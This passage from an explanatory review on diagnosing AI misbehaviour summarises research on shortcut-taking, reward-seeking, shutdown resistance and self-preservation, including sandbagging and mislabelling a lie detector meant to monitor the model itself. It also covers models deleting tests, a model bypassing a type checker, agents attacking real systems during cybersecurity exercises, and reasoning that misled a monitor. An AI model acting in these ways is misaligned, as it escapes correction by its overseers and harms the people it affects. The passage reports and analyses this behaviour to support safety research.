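Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested efficacy more plainly. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each.

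When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8 percent of runs if it helped with the task and in less than 1 percent if it didn't. When the rules forbade it, agents took it in 4 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 if that procedure was blocked. Stressing that success was critical made no difference.

One would expect this of agents that act to complete the task. The researchers' audit also supports this reading, because the agent had tried the official procedure first in 74 of the 83 cases the audit confirmed as shortcuts towards the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. The models may have responded to usefulness here, and hardly at all in the UK study, because here their tools showed them that the official procedure had failed and what the shortcut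 would fix.

### Teaching a model that its grader and users disagree

A strategic factor can also be a belief. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model pursuing the intended objective behaves identically to one pursuing the grader's approval, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour in CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two objectives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

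They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. According to these documents, the grader rewards one way of writing code, such as building a list in a single expression, while users prefer another, such as using a loop. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and do whatever it thought the evaluators wanted.

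The method needs two parties with opposite preferences because a model that learns only one party's preference may assume the other shares it. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law favoured the compact style. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law.

They then compared how often the two copies used the compact style:

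gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when users prefer it)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The gap is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and it is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

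They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run. Gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The method also worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often two of the versions broke the promise.

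| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, where it could finish its task only by falsifying a report.

This is good evidence that the grader's approval was an unintended target of the late version, at least on these tasks. The model's actions changed with its beliefs, but they still served the grader.

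This is weaker evidence that the model has the same goal in every situation. The increase over training was smaller and less certain on some coding tests, perhaps because the models recalled the documents less often on those tests. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks, not as a trait that a model either has or lacks. Their definition covers models that seek approval as a final aim and models that seek it to avoid modification, and the two could behave very differently when nobody is grading them. The trend comes from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

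Some support comes from two models that the researchers had not trained themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them to cheat on coding tests by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so learning to cheat seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

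### The shutdown dispute

Researchers disagree about why some models prevent their own shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script.

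*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether people could switch off a dangerous AI, summarises how often models resisted shutdown under different instructions. Without any instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

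Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. In some versions of the experiment, models resisted up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and argued that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. When the team stated that shutdown took priority and that complying meant continuing to run the command, there was no resistance in 1,000 runs with Gemini and 500 each with o3 and o4-mini.

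The team also changed two strategic factors. First, they told the models that shutdown would wipe them and that a newer model would replace them, which should matter a great deal to a model protecting itself. All three models still complied every time. Second, they moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, so it no longer threatened the task. All three then complied even with the original, less explicit instructions. Both results suggest that these models had been protecting the task.

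Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behaviour less convincingly, and the DeepMind team did not test that model. If the only problem had been ambiguity about which instruction took priority, telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even at the expense of the task should have resolved it, but its rate of resisting shutdown fell only from 72 to 67 percent. The drop to 2 percent under the strongest wording looks more like a forceful instruction overriding a strong tendency to finish the task.

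Thorstad observes that the remaining resistance came mostly from Grok 4, in a single task where continuing did no significant harm. He concludes that the experiment gives little reason to expect models to resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. That is a fair reply to the argument about catastrophe, but it does not establish what Grok 4 was doing.

### Is protecting a task goal-directed?

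Critics of the DeepMind account reply that protecting a task is itself goal-directed behaviour. Under the instrumental convergence argument, almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its work once it is switched off. These critics see a model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems as an example of this. They add that an instruction that names shutdown may remove this behaviour without affecting other harmful ways of getting a task done.

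Defenders of the ambiguity explanation answer that the source of the goal matters. If the model takes its goal from the user's instructions, the user can limit that goal with further instructions. A goal learned in training might be harder to limit this way.

The critics are right that the behaviour was coherent. A model that finds a script, works out what it does and disables it to reach the next problem is competently pursuing an outcome, and when its user has clearly said to let the shutdown happen, that outcome is an unintended target. But the DeepMind results are evidence that survival is not the target in the models they cover. They also suggest that a developer should first make the order of priorities explicit, and then check whether the model still puts the task first when a different safeguard is in the way.

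### Changing who bears the cost

Newer evidence suggests that models sometimes protect the task and sometimes themselves. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person lets an agent make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or report its own fault. They defined "self-preservation" as any attempt by the agent, for whatever reason, to prevent, delay or reverse its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and found it in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes.

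In 12 of the scenarios, they changed one pressure at a time. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode halved the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome the person needed, from 24 to 12 percent. The effect depended on the reason the agent gave:

| Episodes with self-preservation in which the agent cites | All pressures high | Restriction instead of deletion | Work less likely to fail without the agent |
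|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fate | 10% | 3% | About the same |
| The task | 12% | 12% | About 6% |

Part of the fall in the first row is expected, because an agent that does not face deletion has less to say about its fate. But the agents' actions changed along with their explanations. The milder consequence cut outcome-blocking self-preservation by 39 percentage points in Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to any of the changes.

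Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that ask for the same decision but change who bears the consequences, so the comparison does not depend on what the agent says about its reasons. In one pair, an agent labelling transcripts to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21 percent of cases when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7 percent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another pair, an agent deliberately gave wrong answers on a test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no such consequence.

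Other paired comparisons gave evidence against a self-protection motive. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Behavior that looked like self-preservation appeared in 51 percent of episodes when a cost cut would remove the agent, and in 64 percent when the same cut would remove an ordinary software tool instead.

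## Investigating a single incident

The experiments on strategic factors used scenarios that researchers had designed and could run thousands of times. After a real incident, an evaluator must work out from one transcript why the model acted as it did. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, sets out a method for this work, which the researchers also call model forensics. They practised it in six environments where models do something worrying without being pushed to by the prompt.

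### Mistake or misalignment

The method is meant to establish whether a bad action was a mistake or misalignment. It was a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against what the user wanted.

Both terms concern what the model knew, whereas "unintended target" concerns what its behaviour brings about. The agent that followed the anti-expert pursued an unintended target with great skill, but nothing suggests it knew that anyone wanted something else, so its failure was a mistake in the forensic sense. A verdict of "mistake" therefore doesn't rule out an unintended target, and the developer may still have to retrain the model.

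Investigators begin by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between its actions, and listing possible explanations. They then test what each explanation predicts by changing the prompt or the environment. Nobody has a record of the true cause, so researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments. Agreement is poor evidence if the experiments share a weakness. Asking the model about its motives in five different ways is hardly better than asking once, because whatever distorts one answer may distort them all.

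Removing a suspected cause can give misleading results. The edit may remove only part of the cause, or accidentally change something else. If two causes are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing either one alone makes no difference, so both look irrelevant.

### What a rerun requires

Investigators can do little of this unless they can rerun the incident. At a minimum, the developer must keep the full history of messages, including the replies from the model's tools, and snapshots of the file system. The investigators also need the same version of the model. A rerun may still differ from the original if the agent used a live outside service, such as a website that has since changed. A language model can simulate the service's replies, though the agent may notice that something is wrong.

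With a good record, investigators can restart the model from different points in the transcript to find where the bad action became likely. If restarts from the halfway point nearly always lead to the bad action, the decisive step probably came earlier, so they try the quarter point next. If a single step was decisive, ten rounds of halving would narrow 1,000 steps down to one.

Someone also has to notice the incident, so the developer must monitor its agents' work. The monitoring must raise few false alarms, because investigating every odd transcript would take too much labour.

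### A model that avoids tedious work

In one of the six environments, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model, works on a small task in a software library. The user asks it to install a type checker that runs before every commit (a saved set of changes), add a marker file and commit that file. A type checker looks for code that uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where a number belongs. The library already contains many type errors, so the checker blocks the commit. The model can either fix them all or bypass the checker, which violates its instructions. It bypassed the checker in 13 percent of runs.

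The model often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. These remarks suggested either that the model was avoiding effort or that it sincerely thought it should leave the errors alone.

If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should evade less often when there is less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of type errors, the evasion rate fell smoothly. This does not rule out an honest misunderstanding, since a model might reasonably doubt that a user who asked for a small change wanted hundreds of edits. The researchers therefore described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what the model should do. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors unfixed, but it never did.

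The two results support each other, and the researchers conclude that the model has a real disposition towards actions that take less effort. On that reading, saving effort was an unintended objective, at least in this kind of task.

It is harder to establish whether the model knew that the user would object. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide the evasion, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would reveal the evasion. Kimi did not choose a narrow review more often after evading the errors than after fixing them.

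This is weak evidence of innocence. The model may have suspected a test, or failed to see that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover up what it had done. Rare concealment is also easy to miss. In 100 runs there would be about 13 evasions, and if the model hid one evasion in ten, there would be a 25 percent chance that none of the 13 was hidden. The result would be stronger evidence if the same test had first caught a model known to be hiding something. The researchers call this an absence-of-evidence case and say that confounds limit their confidence in it.

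The third-person answers don't settle the matter either. They show that Kimi could tell what the user wanted, but not that it had this in mind while it was working. A model's third-person judgment can differ widely from its judgment of its own conduct. In *Why did my model do that?*, a LessWrong post on the same line of research, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80 percent of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when asked about the same conduct in the third person.

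### Alarming actions with ordinary causes

Other investigations have found a more innocent explanation than a model's behaviour first suggested. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models were more reluctant to help with certain kinds of safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. This reluctance could have been a sign of self-interest. When Anthropic looked into similar refusals by Claude Opus 4.6, it found that the model may have interpreted the requests as jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules).

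In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs of a scenario where it faced deletion. Its prompt included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18 percent. The instruction clearly mattered, but the worry about circular analysis applies because the scenario's designers had set out to produce drastic behaviour. The blackmail that continued without the instruction also needs an explanation.

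Kimi K2 Thinking is a more doubtful example. Its task was to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, better at mathematics in general. Instead, it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers took this to mean that the model had shown poor judgement rather than cheated on purpose. But a required check for cheating is also a sign that somebody cares about it, so it could deter deliberate cheating too.

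### How far to trust written reasoning

All these investigations began with what the model wrote, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. In one, the model writes meaningless filler while it computes the answer internally. The paper proposes simple metrics for telling such faults apart and tests them on models trained to have the faults.

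Investigators can check whether a particular thought mattered by deleting it and letting the model continue from there. In one environment, DeepSeek R1 deceived people, apparently to stay consistent with what an earlier copy of itself had done. Removing sentences in which it identified with that copy lowered the rate of deception from 46.9 to 33 percent, so the thought was one cause among several. But in the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

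Models can also cite real reasons out of proportion to their influence. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and the model discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority. It raised the alarm in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when the researchers removed several reasons at once.

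Written reasoning is nevertheless hard to replace, because investigators can use it to work out what to test. Even with a perfect device for answering yes-or-no questions about a model's motives, they would still have to think of the right question. When Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results, few people would have thought to ask whether it was treating the testers' planted text as an attack. If future models stop reasoning in readable text, investigators will need another source of hypotheses.

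### Anthropic's two diagnoses

In July 2026, Anthropic relied too heavily on what its models had written when it diagnosed three incidents, and it later withdrew the diagnosis. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises in which a model attacks a simulated target to find hidden information. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise.

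Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later, says that the company should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It diagnoses two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it has examined in less depth.

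In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software on a public site while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. The investigators showed each tool output the model had received, without any context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 percent of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read them that way only 1 percent of the time. It attributed them to the simulation 72 percent of the time and otherwise ignored the question.

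The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system when it had no task to finish. Some of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since the prompt had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies did not see that prompt. But that would not explain why Mythos 5 still went ahead about as often after the investigators edited the transcript to make the signs of a real system more obvious. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, these edits raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent.

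### Three models, three explanations

The same technique showed that the models had attacked real systems for different reasons. Each row of the table describes something the investigators added to a transcript before rerunning the model from that point.

| Model | Addition to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as before |
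| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet | It never went ahead by the original route |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
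| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23% of reruns, mostly just reading data |

Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company, so further proof of this changed nothing. It had assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. It said it had authorisation in 75 percent of answers, but always conceded that it had none when the investigators asked who had granted it.

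The research model's conduct depended much more on whether it thought the target was real. In the original run, it stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, and Anthropic's July report cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when the investigators restarted the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, which suggests that the original result was lucky. In another test, they told the model that it could end the task if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of losing its intended target, so it may have kept going in the other runs partly because it had no other way to end the task.

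Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task made the model stop in 90 percent of reruns when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the momentum of the model's recent activity overrode the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

### Did the model know?

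The forensic definitions require an answer to this question, and the evidence on Mythos 5 is mixed. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88 percent of answers. Later in the run, that figure fell to almost zero. The model also admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told that no operator would read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

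Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It did find hints of some hidden doubt using interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. One tool, which translates this activity into sentences, indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated. The tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats its output as only weakly suggestive.

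A model that acknowledges a risk and then reasons itself out of that belief does not fit the definition of a mistake or of misalignment well, because it recognized the risk at first but may no longer have believed in it when it acted. Anthropic's two labels avoid this difficulty because they describe how the model handled evidence and risk, regardless of what it knew when it acted. The labels also don't attribute a different goal to the model, since the investigators found no sign of any goal beyond completing the assigned exercise.

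The model's reasoning also made the behaviour harder to detect. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor, a language model meant to catch such behaviour. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the rest as harmless. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about half. Removing the reasoning won't always help, though, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written down the harm it had caused.

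### The search for a root cause

Anthropic searched its training data for what had taught Mythos 5 to reason this way and found no single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred in training, such as deciding that a forbidden step was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. The share of episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4 percent early in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning to 2.0 percent late in it, whereas it should have risen if training had rewarded the habit.

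About 0.025 percent of episodes matched the incident more closely. In these, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that nothing around it was real. Most of them came from flawed computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, and in those cases the model was right that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulated settings may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

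A decision during development probably contributed too. Anthropic had built impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with an early set of these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, the company took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of these tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

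A tendency to biased reasoning seems unlikely to explain by itself why Mythos 5 went so far. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all scored worse on average than Mythos 5 on the same measure, but they took severely harmful actions far less often when Anthropic recreated the exercise.

### What testing before release had missed

Anthropic had tested all its released models for misalignment, but never in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved using only the permitted systems. It has since added such a test. It is also extending its evaluations to runs of thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and settings with several agents.

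In the recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A more serious problem is that in every run with severe harm, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was correct.

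Models may behave differently in a test. Researchers have seen Gemini models work out which misaligned action a test was designed to elicit and take it on purpose. An evaluator who took that action at face value would be measuring the model's guess about what the evaluator wanted. Investigators can check for this by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In the case of the email to investors, Kimi K2.5 raised the alarm about equally often in both. But a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. In a separate study of simulated deployments, Anthropic chose its main cases from transcripts where the model never mentioned an evaluation, and said that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

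A model's belief that it is in a simulation is also a poor excuse for harm. In the original incidents, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, but 15 outside systems ran its software. If a model will do anything in a setting it considers fake, its safety depends on how well it can tell what is real.

### Whether models have motives

Words such as "lazy", "reckless" and "knew" are normally used to describe people and may not fit a language model. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that much research on human-like misalignment claims more than its evidence supports. Concepts such as intention have no agreed formal definition, so researchers measure stand-ins for them. The same behaviour can come from following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded, or pursuing an internal goal.

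They also found that the measurements can be fragile. When they scored one set of model responses with different versions of an automated judge and slightly different cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Anthropic's incident assessment also relied heavily on automated judges. Anthropic has most confidence in its comparisons between conditions, such as those using the edited transcripts, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient will affect both sides in much the same way.

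Researchers in model forensics accept part of this criticism. One process inside a model might drive an action while another registers disapproval of it, so the question of whether "the model" knew may have no clear answer. They define a motivation more modestly, as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. This resembles the reasoning behind *Agents and Devices*, that attributing a goal is worthwhile if it improves prediction.

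The modest definition works well for laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking, because "it avoids effort" correctly predicted the effect of reducing the work. It is less useful for deciding whether an action was a mistake or misalignment, since that depends on what the model knew. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claim. By that standard, the Kimi experiments support a claim about behaviour, but a claim that the model knowingly defied its user would need more evidence.

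### Judging an explanation by its predictions

A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built on this idea that investigates odd behaviour automatically. The target model first answers each prompt 30 times, and another model picks out anything unexpected. An agent then runs between 5 and 15 experiments on each behaviour, each time editing the prompt, collecting new answers and measuring how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

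In one case, Google's open model Gemma made a coding error in a random-number function. The proposed explanation was that the function's parameter names had misled the model, which predicts that renaming them will prevent the error. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit and do not treat such explanations as established, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

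The researchers used those measurements to test interpretability tools. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and it didn't change when the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better.

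The tools sometimes helped. In the random-number case, one tool's output indicated that Gemma was probably generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor. Most described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but didn't indicate whether one had caused the other.

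This finding applies most directly to simple behaviour such as coding slips. More elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces inside a model. Investigators also tend to use these tools when they cannot run a clean experiment, or when they want to know what a model believed rather than what caused its action. Even so, a claim about belief often implies one about causes. A report that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic could test this by adding a notice that access was forbidden.

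Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until somebody tests them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. They also observe that most published case studies do not report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers cannot tell how much the tools added.

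## A worked diagnosis and what each verdict implies

To reach a verdict, an evaluator has to combine evidence from several of the diagnostic tests described so far. In an invented example, a developer runs a coding agent ten times on each of 20 software projects to fix bugs, and accepts the work if all of a project's tests pass. In 24 of the 200 runs, the agent deletes tests that its code fails. Three projects account for nine, seven and six of these runs, and two others account for one each.

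The evaluator considers three explanations and gives each a prior probability, which is a judgement made before looking any further:

- **Noise (0.5).** The deletions are accidents of sampling.
- **A repeatable mistake (0.3).** The agent wrongly takes deleting a failing test to be part of the job, perhaps because it believes the test is out of date.
- **An unintended target (0.2).** The agent works towards a state in which all tests pass, whether or not the code is right.

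The priors add up to 1, so the evaluator assumes that a single explanation covers all 24 runs. But the two isolated deletions could easily have a different cause from the rest.

### Updating on three findings

For each finding, the evaluator estimates how likely it would be under each explanation. The evaluator then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each explanation's probability by that likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

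The first finding is that the deletions cluster on a few projects. A mistake and an unintended target both predict this, because only some projects contain a test that the agent cannot pass honestly. If accidents were equally likely in every run, so much clustering would be practically impossible. The likelihood of 0.1 under noise allows for accidents that can happen only where a test keeps failing. The calculation for the unintended target is

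0.2 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.45 ≈ 36%

Next, the evaluator tells the agent that passing the tests no longer affects its score, and the agent deletes fewer tests. Finally, the evaluator describes the situation to the agent in the third person, as researchers did with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the agent says that deleting the tests was wrong.

| | Noise | Repeatable mistake | Unintended target |
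|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of clustering | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *Probability so far* | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| Likelihood of fewer deletions when passing doesn't count | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *Probability so far* | 3% | 27% | 71% |
| Likelihood of calling the deletion wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| *Final probability* | 3% | 5% | 92% |

Multiplying everything at once gives the same answer. The products are 0.0025 for noise, 0.0048 for a mistake and 0.0896 for an unintended target. They sum to 0.0969, and the unintended target accounts for 92 percent of that.

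### How far the result depends on the assumed likelihoods

Clustering makes noise unlikely but does not help to separate the other two explanations. The odds of an unintended target against a mistake are

(0.2/0.3) × (0.8/0.8) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.1) ≈ 0.67 × 1 × 4 × 7 ≈ 19

The verdict therefore depends mostly on the 4 and the 7, which are both guesses. Experiments with real agents give some reason to think both are too high.

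Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, did the same with newer models and 20 small tasks. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that they would accept the work when all tests passed. Five of the seven models cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 103 of 120 runs. The researchers then told the agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave the contradictory test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with this added instruction.

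Some of those agents may have read "accepted when all tests pass" as permission to delete tests. That misreading is a mistake, but an agent that made it would also delete fewer tests once it learned that passing didn't count. The likelihood of the second finding under a mistake could then be 0.6 instead of 0.2, which would lower the probability of an unintended target from 71 to 46 percent after two findings, and from 92 to 84 percent after three.

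The third finding is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 written dilemmas, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever chose the shortcut. Opus 5.5 also never cheated on the programming tasks. If models disapprove of shortcuts regardless of what they do in practice, the evaluator learns little from their disapproval. A model may also condemn behavior described in the third person that it accepts in its own conduct, as Kimi K2 Thinking did. If the likelihoods under a mistake are 0.4 instead of 0.1 for the third finding and 0.6 for the second, the final figure is only 60 percent.

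Other changes matter less. An agent that deletes tests by accident should nearly always call the deletion wrong, so the 0.5 assigned under noise is probably too low. But raising it to 0.95 lowers the result only to 90 percent, because clustering had already made noise unlikely. Reducing the prior for an unintended target from 0.2 to 0.05 gives 72 percent. The right prior may depend on the model, since *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

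The evaluator should also settle the likelihoods before seeing the results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly constructed. That is sensible, but the likelihoods should then account for that possibility. If the evaluator would have blamed an unchanged deletion rate on the agent overlooking the message about scoring, then a fall was less than 80 percent likely under an unintended target. If that likelihood is 50 percent instead, the final figure is 88 percent.

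### When two findings share a cause

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true explanation is known, one finding doesn't help predict another. Medical tests can violate this assumption. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* compared five tests for a bacterial infection. A model that assumed conditional independence predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. If two tests can both react to the same harmless substance, a patient with one false positive is likely to have another, so the second result adds little evidence.

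Repeating a test has the same limitation. According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, even a very uninformative test leads to a sure diagnosis if it is repeated enough times and the repetitions are conditionally independent. A model's answers to repeated questions about its conduct are seldom conditionally independent.

For the coding agent, the shared cause might be that the model recognises a test. A message about scoring could make it suspect an evaluation and behave well, and the same suspicion could lead it to give the approved answer about deletion. The correct calculation for the two findings together is

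P(second and third | explanation) = P(second | explanation) × P(third | explanation and second)

If the third finding would follow from the second under every explanation, the last factor is 1 in every column. The evaluator must then drop it, and the probability of an unintended target stays at 71 percent. If there is an even chance that the third finding only repeated the second, that probability is 78 percent.

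Dropping the third finding removes the double counting, but the second finding is still in doubt. If the agent deleted fewer tests only because it recognised an evaluation, the second finding isn't evidence of an unintended target either, and the figure goes back to 36 percent.

Double counting can also make a model look safer than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research papers whose errors are correlated. If developers treated these papers as independent evidence, they could be reassured that a model is unlikely to be scheming, even though the papers amount to one uncertain result.

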